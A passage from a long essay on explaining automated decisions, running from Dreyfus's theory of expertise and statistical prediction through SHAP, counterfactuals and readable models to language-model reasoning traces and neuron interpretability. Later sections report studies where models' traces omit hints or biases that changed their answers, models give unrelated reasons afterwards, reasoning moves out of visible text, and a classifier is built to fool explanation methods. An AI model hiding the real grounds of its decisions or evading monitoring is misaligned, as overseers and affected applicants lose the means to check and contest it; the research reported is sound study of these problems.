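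Suppose the lender had built its scorecard by interviewing a loan officer with twenty years' experience. She might repeat a rule from her training manual and tell the programmer to take off 40 points for each missed payment. In practice, she overlooks a missed payment when the applicant has just changed banks, and worries about one when the applicant has also stopped answering letters. The scorecard would be clear but would misrepresent how she decides.

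### An experienced manager inside a model

Stuart Dreyfus's 1981 report applied the theory to business. A formal model, as he described it, breaks a situation into separate elements and recombines them by rules. For the stocking of spare parts, a simple model might consist of:

- a state variable, the number of parts in stock this week (s);
- a decision variable, the number to order (q);
- a constraint, s + q ≤ 500, because the shelves hold no more;
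- a rule for the dynamics, next week's stock = s + q − this week's sales;
- a criterion, to minimise 2 × (parts left over) + 50 × (customers turned away).

A computer can find the best order to place if it has a forecast of demand. Stuart Dreyfus argued that a manager who helps build a model for this has to reason like someone less experienced at almost every step.

The first problem is choosing the state variables. Henry Mintzberg observed managers at work and found that they prefer fresh, concrete information, even gossip, to routine reports, while models use the summary figures in those reports. A rumour that the largest customer is about to change supplier would be left out of the state variables. To choose the variables, the manager also has to say in the abstract what matters, when in a real situation it would simply stand out, and this is proficient reasoning at best. If the model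 covers many future periods, what matters may change, and a manager who tries to work this out in advance is only competent. A modeller who includes every factor anyone can think of gets the performance of an advanced beginner, and one who admits only objective measurements gets that of a novice.

Managers can list today's options, including the one they would choose by intuition, with little difficulty. Specifying the decision variables becomes harder when the model includes later decisions, because the manager must then choose actions for a future described by only a few numbers. Similarly, experienced drivers react well on the road but cannot say accurately what they would do at a given speed and visibility. Stuart Dreyfus thought that planning later decisions this way returns the manager to the level of an advanced beginner.

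Constraints do the least damage. Managers learn from experience what is unacceptable as well as what is impossible, and a formula leaves out some of this knowledge, but he saw no new kind of difficulty here.

The dynamics require a rule that predicts results, and managers have no such rule in mind. They may feel sure that an action will work without being able to compute its effects. A modeller can fit a rule to the predictions a manager can make, but has to take it on faith that the rule holds in other cases. Stuart Dreyfus had learned not to trust the local railway, yet could not say what fraction of his trips had gone wrong. Experience also teaches people to expect surprises, and sometimes to wait for that reason alone. A modeller can assign a probability to "something unexpected", but cannot list the decisions that would follow it.

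The criterion needs weights, such as the 2 and the 50 in the spare-parts model. According to Stuart Dreyfus, experienced managers think in weights only after they have decided, when they want to justify the decision. They then choose whatever weights produce the result they want, usually without meaning to deceive anyone.

He concluded that organizations could choose to be "transparent and novice or mysterious and expert". He wrote that managers with proven expertise should not have to explain their decisions in formal terms and should reject any model that contradicts their intuition. He accepted models for clearly defined problems such as blending petroleum, and for new situations in which nobody is an expert. He also accepted them for spare parts, because although he believed a talented expert would do better, a model would free the expert for more important work.

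All of this assumes that experienced managers decide better than beginners, which Stuart Dreyfus admitted he could not show. Luck and skill are hard to separate in management, so he took the superiority of experienced managers "as axiomatic", by analogy with driving, chess and poker. If the assumption was false, he wrote, his conclusions about the limits of models were unjustified. The analogy is weak on the most important point, which is how much people can learn from their results. A chess player can play thousands of games and learns the result of each within hours, while a manager may decide on a merger twice in a career and learn how it went only years later, after many other things have affected the outcome.

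He suggested that a fair test would be to have professional poker players compete against mathematical models. Computer scientists later ran this test. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker, and in 2019 its successor Pluribus beat professionals at tables of six. Both programs worked out most of their strategy by playing against themselves, without relying on rules collected from experts. The results therefore refute his belief that experts would stay ahead of any formal model, but not his account of why interviews with experts produce poor models.

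### What people lose when they must give steps

The brothers' 1986 book *Mind over Machine* brought the theory to a wide audience and applied it to expert systems. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, explains that Hubert had once been fairly optimistic about such systems because specialised fields seemed to need little common sense. Through the study of how people acquire skills, he came to think that these programs could often perform like an advanced student but never like an expert.

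The brothers thought that experts with time to reflect should examine their intuitions rather than act on impulse. They called this deliberative rationality, and distinguished it from the calculative rationality of beginners and competent performers, who apply rules to separate facts and try to improve the rules. Experts who deliberate look at the situation from another angle or ask colleagues who see it differently, but do not try to rebuild the intuition from rules. For example, a loan officer who feels uneasy about an applicant would be deliberating if she asked a colleague to read the file without telling him her view.

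Dreyfus and Dreyfus feared that institutions were replacing deliberation with calculation. Their example was a ballistics expert who has examined thousands of bullets and the guns that fired them, and has no doubt that a particular gun fired a particular bullet. A court would not accept his certainty as evidence. He has to point to individual marks and connect them to the gun by general principles, and the brothers said he is no expert at that. Courts therefore ignore some wise and honest witnesses and seek out people who are good at constructing arguments. The brothers added that judges demand such explanations from witnesses but rarely explain their own choice between conflicting precedents.

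The Dreyfus brothers thought that expertise could die out because people who share a decision want explicit steps they can discuss, so those who can supply steps advance. Training may have the same effect. Brey reports that Hubert Dreyfus approved of teaching programs for drill and for the early stages of a subject, but expected them to hold back advanced students, who at some point have to stop relying on rules. The brothers offered no measurements of such a decline. At the Bank of America, staff handled unusual transactions case by case until the computer needed rules. Their loss of discretion fits the brothers' description, but nobody showed that the exceptions they had made were good ones.

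Weizenbaum complained about patchwork programs that nobody could understand, whereas the programs in the Dreyfus brothers' argument are usually easy to understand. Stuart Dreyfus granted that when a model is built only on objective facts, people can dispute the complete explanation of a decision. In his account, the manager's judgement is opaque. When an organization forces that judgement into rules, it loses human understanding in the sense of the ability to respond well to a situation, with or without a stated rationale.

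The brothers came closest to saying that machines are inscrutable when they wrote about neural networks, learned models loosely inspired by the brain. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) observed that one cannot interpret a trained network's computation as applying a theory of its subject. They retold a story, which they called a legend, about an army network trained to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day. They also warned that two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones, which leaves little reason to trust either. This warning concerns reliability more than the absence of reasons for a decision. Brey, rather than the brothers, remarked that users have little or no understanding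 of the criteria by which intelligent systems decide.

The brothers' view therefore poses a problem for the other critics. If nobody can judge a decision without its rationale, nobody can judge an expert's unexplained decision either. The brothers said a jury should assess the ballistics witness by "his past record and good judgment", but a bank could defend an opaque model in the same way.

### Formulas against experts

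Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas long before Stuart Dreyfus wrote his report. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, most of which compared clinical psychologists' forecasts with those of simple formulas. The outcomes being forecast ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

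In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average in studies of human health and behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 63 of the 136 studies and the human judges in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. The formulas had some of their clearest advantages in predicting job turnover and suicide attempts, and in diagnosing throat infections. But in nearly half the studies, an organization would have gained no accuracy by replacing its experts, though it might have saved money.

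Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study of 29 clinicians bears most directly on the Dreyfus theory. The clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that person's judgements. He then applied the 29 formulas to new cases. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

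A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. Suppose a clinician's judgements consist of a formula plus random variation, and measure accuracy as the correlation with the truth. Then

accuracy of the clinician = accuracy of the formula × √(share of the variation in judgements that comes from the formula)

If the formula has an accuracy of 0.40 and accounts for 64% of the variation in the clinician's judgements, the clinician's accuracy is 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. This holds only if the rest of the variation is noise. If the Dreyfus theory is right, the rest should include expertise that no set of weights can express, and removing it should make the predictions worse, but in Goldberg's study removing it usually made them better.

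Stuart Dreyfus objected to evidence of this kind because most experiments ask experts to do something that is not their job. One asked stock analysts for exact probabilities of share prices two weeks ahead. Weather forecasters, who do make predictions every day, were a notable exception to the biases found in other experiments. Goldberg's clinicians also faced an unusual task, since they saw test scores and never met the patients. The objection has some force, but it doesn't apply to every study, since diagnosing a throat infection is an ordinary part of a doctor's job.

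A more important difference is that Stuart Dreyfus was criticising models that programmers build from what experts say. Most of the formulas that beat the clinicians came from records of what had happened to earlier patients, so they did not depend on anyone's ability to state rules. Even if he was right that experts cannot state their judgement as rules, he could still be wrong to advise them to ignore any model that disagrees with them.

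### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They named two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, signs that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

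Firefighters can meet both conditions, because a building often gives signs before it collapses and an experienced commander has seen many fires. People who pick shares cannot, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Some environments give misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century physician had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

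An expert's confidence does not show that their judgement is sound. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his forecasts were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. Skill can also vary between tasks within one profession. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud.

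Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that since the 1990s researchers have come to agree that expertise in decision-making is real but arises only under particular conditions. This weakens Stuart Dreyfus's argument in the area he cared about most, because decisions about diversification, expansion and the choice of executives come up rarely, and their results are ambiguous and slow to appear. An experienced manager may have excellent intuition about whether a supplier will deliver on time but very little about whether to buy a competitor.

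Formulas have no automatic advantage there either. Kahneman and Klein say a good formula requires, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A company considering its first merger lacks all of these, so neither an executive's certainty nor a consultant's model deserves much trust.

Ballistics examiners rarely find out in real cases whether an identification was correct, so the witness who has examined thousands of bullets may have had a lot of practice with almost no feedback. A court is right to give little weight to his certainty. It could reasonably ask how often he is correct in tests where the testers know which gun fired each bullet.

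For personal loans, Kahneman and Klein recommend that algorithms replace loan officers. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so a formula has the advantage of applying every sign consistently. They say the switch to algorithms has made lending faster, cheaper and fairer, but a formula fitted to old loans can reproduce the prejudices of the people who granted them.

They also describe a case that challenges the claim that experts cannot state their grounds. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular infants and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers checked their findings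 with nurses at another hospital and based a training programme on these cues.

Much of the nurses' knowledge was transferable, although Stuart Dreyfus had written that an expert's knowledge cannot be transferred to the mind of a modeller. But he and his brother seem to have been right about the method, since the nurses could describe what they had noticed in particular cases after failing to give a general account. The training programme may have given new nurses a better start without making them experts, because a list of cues does not include the skill of weighing them in a sick child.

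### Expert systems and what replaced them

When the brothers revised their essay in the late 1990s, they reported that almost all the companies selling expert systems had gone out of business, and they took this as support for their theory. But companies fail for many reasons, and the claim that expert systems are never as good as experts was too strong. One of the systems they discussed was Stanford's MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists assessed treatments for ten cases of meningitis. They judged MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

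Chess was a harder case for the brothers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by using explicit rules to score positions and searching through an enormous number of possible moves. Stuart Dreyfus had warned in 1981 that success in chess would prove nothing about business, because a chess position is completely specified. Brey likewise doubted that Deep Blue's method would carry over to medicine or economics, and it did not; the programs that later succeeded across many fields were learned models.

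In 1992 Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that neural networks fitted their view of skill, because networks learn from cases without anyone giving them a theory of the subject. They thought networks might one day become expert in isolated domains such as chess. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network on positions from 10 million games, using scores from a conventional chess program. The network picked its moves without looking ahead and reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. Kaplan had played in a similar way when he added up numbers during a game.

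The brothers saw no grounds for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the twenty-first century, but later progress has counted against that view. In 2001 Brey could list tasks that no program did well, including answering open-ended questions about a text, interpreting images and solving creative problems. As of December 2026, learned models do all three, write working software, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Nobody achieved this by collecting rules from experts, so the brothers' diagnosis of expert systems has held up much better than their forecast about machines.

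Machine learning has also reversed Stuart Dreyfus's choice. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a learned model gives up a transparent novice for a mysterious system that may well predict defaults better than its most experienced loan officer. The model has no stated rules to disclose, for much the same reason the brothers gave for the officer. Its behaviour comes from adjustments made over a very large number of cases. Researchers recovered some of the nurses' unstated reasons by asking them about one infant at a time. A credit model cannot be interviewed, so engineers have to compute an explanation of each refusal from outside the model.

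## Learned models and the explanations computed for them

Nothing inside a learned credit model states why it refused anyone, and this follows from how developers build it. They begin with a formula that contains 100,000 numbers set at random. They run an old loan through the formula and compare the estimated probability of default with what the borrower actually did. If the estimate was 9% and the borrower defaulted, it was too low, and a procedure known as gradient descent moves every number slightly in the direction that would have raised it:

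new number = old number − step size × (increase in error per unit increase in that number)

After many passes through several hundred thousand loans, the estimates become accurate, and the developers save the formula with its final numbers. The file does not record what any number stands for or which loans raised it.

One of the hundreds of intermediate steps might look like this, with each fact rescaled to make the sizes comparable:

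signal = max(0, 0.7 × debt ratio − 0.4 × years at address + 0.2 × missed payments − 1)

The 0.7 doesn't measure how important debt is to the estimate. When the first three terms add up to less than 1, the signal is zero, and it stays at zero if the debt ratio rises slightly. Later steps combine the signal with many others, adding it in one place and subtracting it in another, so more debt can raise one applicant's estimate and lower another's. If the developers fitted the model again from a different random start, they would get different numbers, perhaps with no step like this one, and nearly the same accuracy.

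If the applicant asked why debt counts for 0.7 in this step, the only answer would be that the value helped reduce errors on old loans. That is true of every number in the model, so it gives the applicant nothing to dispute about this refusal.

The designers are in much the same position. Müller notes that programmers give useful labels to the patterns a network finds without really knowing how those patterns came about. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* also acknowledged in 2023 that its researchers understood the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but did not know why it produced the behaviour they saw. Most of the remedies rely on the designers' ability to run the model on altered inputs, which a refused applicant cannot do. Müller thinks these remedies should enable the people who use a system to explain the decisions they base on it, but most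 of the remedies fall short of this.

### Dividing a prediction among the facts

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. A popular version, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members. The share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

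Here n is the number of facts, the sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average estimate when only the facts in S are known. The formula gives the average change in the estimate when fact i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the facts one at a time.

Suppose an applicant has high debt and a missed payment. The estimated risk of default is 0.10 with neither fact known, 0.20 given only the debt, 0.30 given only the missed payment, and 0.60 given both. The two facts can be added to the estimate in two possible orders.

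| Order | Added by the debt | Added by the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Missed payment first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The attributions add up to the whole rise of 0.50, as the formula guarantees, but they don't show how the two facts combine to produce it. The debt alone adds 0.10, and the missed payment alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.20 arises only when both are present, and the formula assigns half of it to each. A model in which debt always added 0.20 and a missed payment always added 0.30 would produce the same attributions.

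The applicant could also be wrong to conclude that clearing the debt would lower the risk by 0.20. The risk of 0.30 for people with a missed payment is an average over those with high and low debts. If 40% of them have high debts, the risk for the others must be 0.10, because 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30. Clearing the debt would then lower this applicant's risk from 0.60 to 0.10, a fall two and a half times the 0.20 attributed to the debt.

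With 300 facts there are 2³⁰⁰ sets to consider, so programs usually have to approximate the formula. Programmers also have to decide how to treat a fact as unknown. They can substitute values from applicants in general or only from applicants who resemble this one, and the two methods can give different attributions for the same refusal.

### The smallest change that would have led to acceptance

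In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have had to be different. A program looks for a counterfactual explanation by solving

minimise the distance between the applicant and an altered applicant, subject to: estimated risk of the altered applicant ≤ 8%

For the applicant whose estimated risk was 9%, the explanation might be that the lender would have approved the application if the debt ratio had been 40% instead of 45%. The lender can give this explanation without publishing the model, and an auditor can confirm it by running the model once. It also gives the applicant useful information, which attributions do not reliably do.

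But other, equally small changes might also have been enough for approval, such as two more years at the same address or a different postcode. The lender chooses which change to report, and could leave out one that would embarrass it. Someone also has to decide how many years at an address are equivalent to a five-point change in debt ratio. The advice can also fail if the applicant pays off more debt than advised and the model rejects the lower ratio, or if the lender has since retrained the model.

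A counterfactual is a true statement about what the model would have done with different inputs. It helps the applicant predict the model's decisions, but not understand why a debt ratio of 45% should count against anyone.

### How computed explanations go wrong

By 2022 researchers had documented serious faults in these methods. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had seen methods disagree about which facts mattered to a prediction. They had no principled way to settle these disagreements and often chose the method they preferred.

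Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest lender could manipulate the explanation. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, work by feeding a model artificial variations of a case, which often look unlike real applications. The researchers built a classifier that detected this difference and discriminated on real cases but used a harmless fact on artificial ones, so the explanations frequently pointed to the harmless fact. The attack requires a dishonest lender, but catching dishonest lenders is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

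In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. They replaced the network's fitted numbers with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods then gave very different pictures, as they should. Others highlighted almost the same outlines as before, so their output had depended mainly on the image. People could easily have found these pictures convincing, because they expect a network to rely on the edges of an object.

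### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organizations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched a model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. This argument is strongest against methods that build a simple imitation of the model. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation, which describes a single result and can be exactly right about it.

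Rudin's more important claim was that opacity often buys no accuracy. For data arranged in meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests, she held that careful developers can usually find a readable model that predicts about as well as an opaque one. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
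- of any age with more than three prior offences.

On data from a Florida county, this was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which teams had to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

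A readable model also lets people find mistakes that a test of accuracy would miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. Doctors could see the effect that a readable model assigned to asthma and remove it.

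There are several good replies to Rudin. A readable model can still base decisions on unacceptable grounds. Her rule list uses sex and age, which many people would reject, though they can at least see that it uses them. Several readable models may also fit the same data equally well but give different grounds, so someone has to choose between them. Seeing the rules may not help people catch errors either. In a 2021 report on experiments with about 3,800 people, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants predicted the outputs of a simple, visible pricing model better than those of a hidden one, but were sometimes worse at noticing the visible model's large mistakes.

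Rudin's case is still strong for our lender, which already has its facts in 300 columns. The lender should at least try to build a readable model and measure any loss in performance. Rudin's argument does not extend to letters, photographs or conversations, where no one has a readable model that performs nearly as well as a learned one.

### What a language model writes before it answers

A lender can also give the whole application, including letters, to a language model. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in text before answering, and the resulting trace looks like the rationale that the credit model lacks. For example, the model might write that a high debt ratio outweighs a clean payment record and recommend refusal. An applicant could contest the refusal by disputing those reasons, provided the model's answer depended on them.

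*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a reasoning trace as faithful if whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the trace. If something in the prompt can affect the answer without going through the trace, the trace may read well and still leave out the cause. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it when the answer changes.

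In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not clearly higher for larger ones. Models acknowledged the hint about the answer key 79.4% of the time, but the hint about an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

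These rates depend heavily on the method of measurement. A second method of classifying the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. An earlier experiment found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, whereas Young found 74.8%, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The experiments consistently show that traces often leave out something that changed the answer, but no single percentage is very reliable.

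By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as suppression. The answers may also have omitted the hint because the prompt asked only for one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of what came before it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint than someone who can read the trace.

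The finding that matters most for the lender comes from an experiment without planted hints, which are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job applicants, university applicants and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A program suggested factors that might affect the decisions, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers called a factor unverbalized if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

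Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. Its reasoning for the refusal described the debt ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval held that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points and those showing proficient English by 4.8.

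The effects were small, so for most applicants the sentence made no difference. The rewriting program may also have changed more than the intended factor, although the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors to limit this. But where the sentence did change the decision, an applicant who read the reasoning and showed that the debt ratio was wrong would not have addressed the actual cause of the decision.

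The experiment also casts doubt on the finding in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that sway them. On the loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unverbalized factors in a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, as in a similar model without reasoning training. Reasoning training may make a model more likely to mention an obvious hint but have little effect on whether it mentions the ordinary details of an application. Models from different companies also varied widely. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, and GPT-4.1 in 6%.

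### Asking afterwards, and reading step by step

After a model refuses someone a loan, the lender might ask it why. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how far such answers can be trusted. They asked three models for lists that nearly always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a sentence in the model's reasoning trace telling it to leave Einstein out, for either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists had exploited his name).

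The share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the planted reason, so text in a trace can change the answer. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models' replies gave the planted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases where it was absurd and 14.2% to 70.9% of cases where it was plausible. The other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover different fields. The planting was artificial and the researchers counted disclosure strictly, so the real problem may be milder. Still, a lender should keep the trace from the time of the decision, because a reply to a later question is weaker evidence.

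Even a complete trace does not show which of its steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, defined the importance of a step by rerunning the model many times from just before and just after it:

importance of a step = chance of the final answer after the step − chance of the final answer before it

In a language model's solution to one geometry problem, two steps began in nearly the same way, with a question about a possible error. The first changed nothing, but the second identified a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, given only the text, identified the important steps better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Even a model trained for the task did poorly when the final answer was right.

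The experiment used fairly small models on mathematics problems, where a missing step may matter more than in a loan decision. Du and colleagues also found that the smallest model was already likely to succeed from the first step in 61% of its responses when it reasoned at length, and in 24% when it did not. Their conclusion that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins is slightly too strong, because each rerun included new reasoning that the model may have needed. They are still right on the narrower point that an applicant who reads a trace of several hundred steps cannot tell which ones to dispute.

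Traces may also be getting less informative. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found two warning signs. Better-trained base models were better at solving problems without writing any reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, could increase a model's control over what it writes. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. The older experiments may therefore overstate how much the newest models' traces reveal.

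### Looking inside the model

If the text is incomplete, researchers can try to read the network directly. They call each intermediate signal in the lender's model a neuron, and say that it fires when the signal is far from zero. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore built a second model to separate the mixture into cleaner parts, and studied that model.

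In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence and could study most neurons directly. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these signals have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Apparent mixtures often turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

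Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on another model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron signals at each step in the part of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although comparing against random text made the task easier. Some neurons did mix unrelated meanings.

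Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so single neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers thought in 2023.

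That does not make a whole decision easy to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its prediction error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At five seconds per description, reading the descriptions for one token in the largest model would take nearly 400 hours. A good tool could filter out the many neurons that would have nothing to do with a loan, but the reader would then have to trust the filter, which is itself an after-the-fact explanation.

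Two large laboratories have meanwhile become less ambitious about fully understanding their models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their Google DeepMind team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

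Some practical tools already work. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe improvements to the J-lens, a technique for reading concepts that a model represents midway through its calculation, whether or not they appear in its text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Neurons usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

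### From a neuron to a ground someone can dispute

One neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's label is short and accurate, but it describes only what the neuron contributes, not why the model arrived at "John" as the answer. With a loan decision, someone must also decide whether a contribution ought to count.

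Suppose auditors of the lender's language model found a neuron that fires on formal English, switched it off, and saw the advantage of formal applications disappear. That would be better evidence than any trace, because it would show a cause of the advantage. An applicant could then object that tone has nothing to do with repaying a loan. The lender might reply that, in its records, people who write formally default less often, and the two sides would at last be arguing about a reason for the decision. In late 2026 researchers can run tests like this for one suspected influence at a time, but they cannot list all the influences on one refusal and show how the model weighed them.

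Arcuschin and colleagues found the preference for formal English by changing applications and counting decisions, without looking inside any model. This method is more practical for an outsider because it requires only the ability to submit many applications. It shows how the model treats a group. To learn whether tone decided a particular refusal, someone would first have to suspect that tone mattered, then resubmit that application in a different tone, preferably several times. A refused applicant can't do this alone. A lender that rents its model can run the test but needs the supplier's help to look at the neurons.

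## Explaining a model's decision to executives

The critics' fourth premise is that the executives who choose to rely on a model do not learn what its builders understand about it. This is likely, because each group that handles the model sees less of it than the one before. One team may work on the lender's credit model for a year, and another may test it for a month. The risk committee may then have twenty minutes and a two-page summary, and the directors who would have to defend the model in public may see only its error rate.

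Executives also consider things the model has no data on, such as a promise to a regulator or the bank's reputation in a town where it has just closed a branch. Even a perfect explanation of the model would therefore cover only part of the basis for their decision.

### Whether managers and analysts must understand each other

Management scientists were arguing about this gap long before learned models were common. Churchman and Schainblatt (1965), in *The Researcher and The Manager*, asked what scientists and managers should each do so that managers put research to use. Vollmer (1965) and Bennis (1965), in replies both titled *Commentary*, discuss the four positions that the paper compared:

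- separate functions: analysts design a solution and managers accept or reject it, and neither group needs to understand the other's work;
- communication: managers learn what the analysts are doing and why;
- persuasion: analysts learn how managers think, in order to overcome their resistance;
- mutual understanding: each group learns the other's problems and point of view.

Churchman and Schainblatt favoured mutual understanding between managers and analysts. Vollmer explained that if only the managers make the effort, they may bend the research to suit the company's objectives, and that if only the analysts do, they may push a solution that they think is good for the managers but that works against the company's goals. For example, a credit analyst might persuade a board to adopt a model that reduces defaults by refusing the customers the bank has promised to serve.

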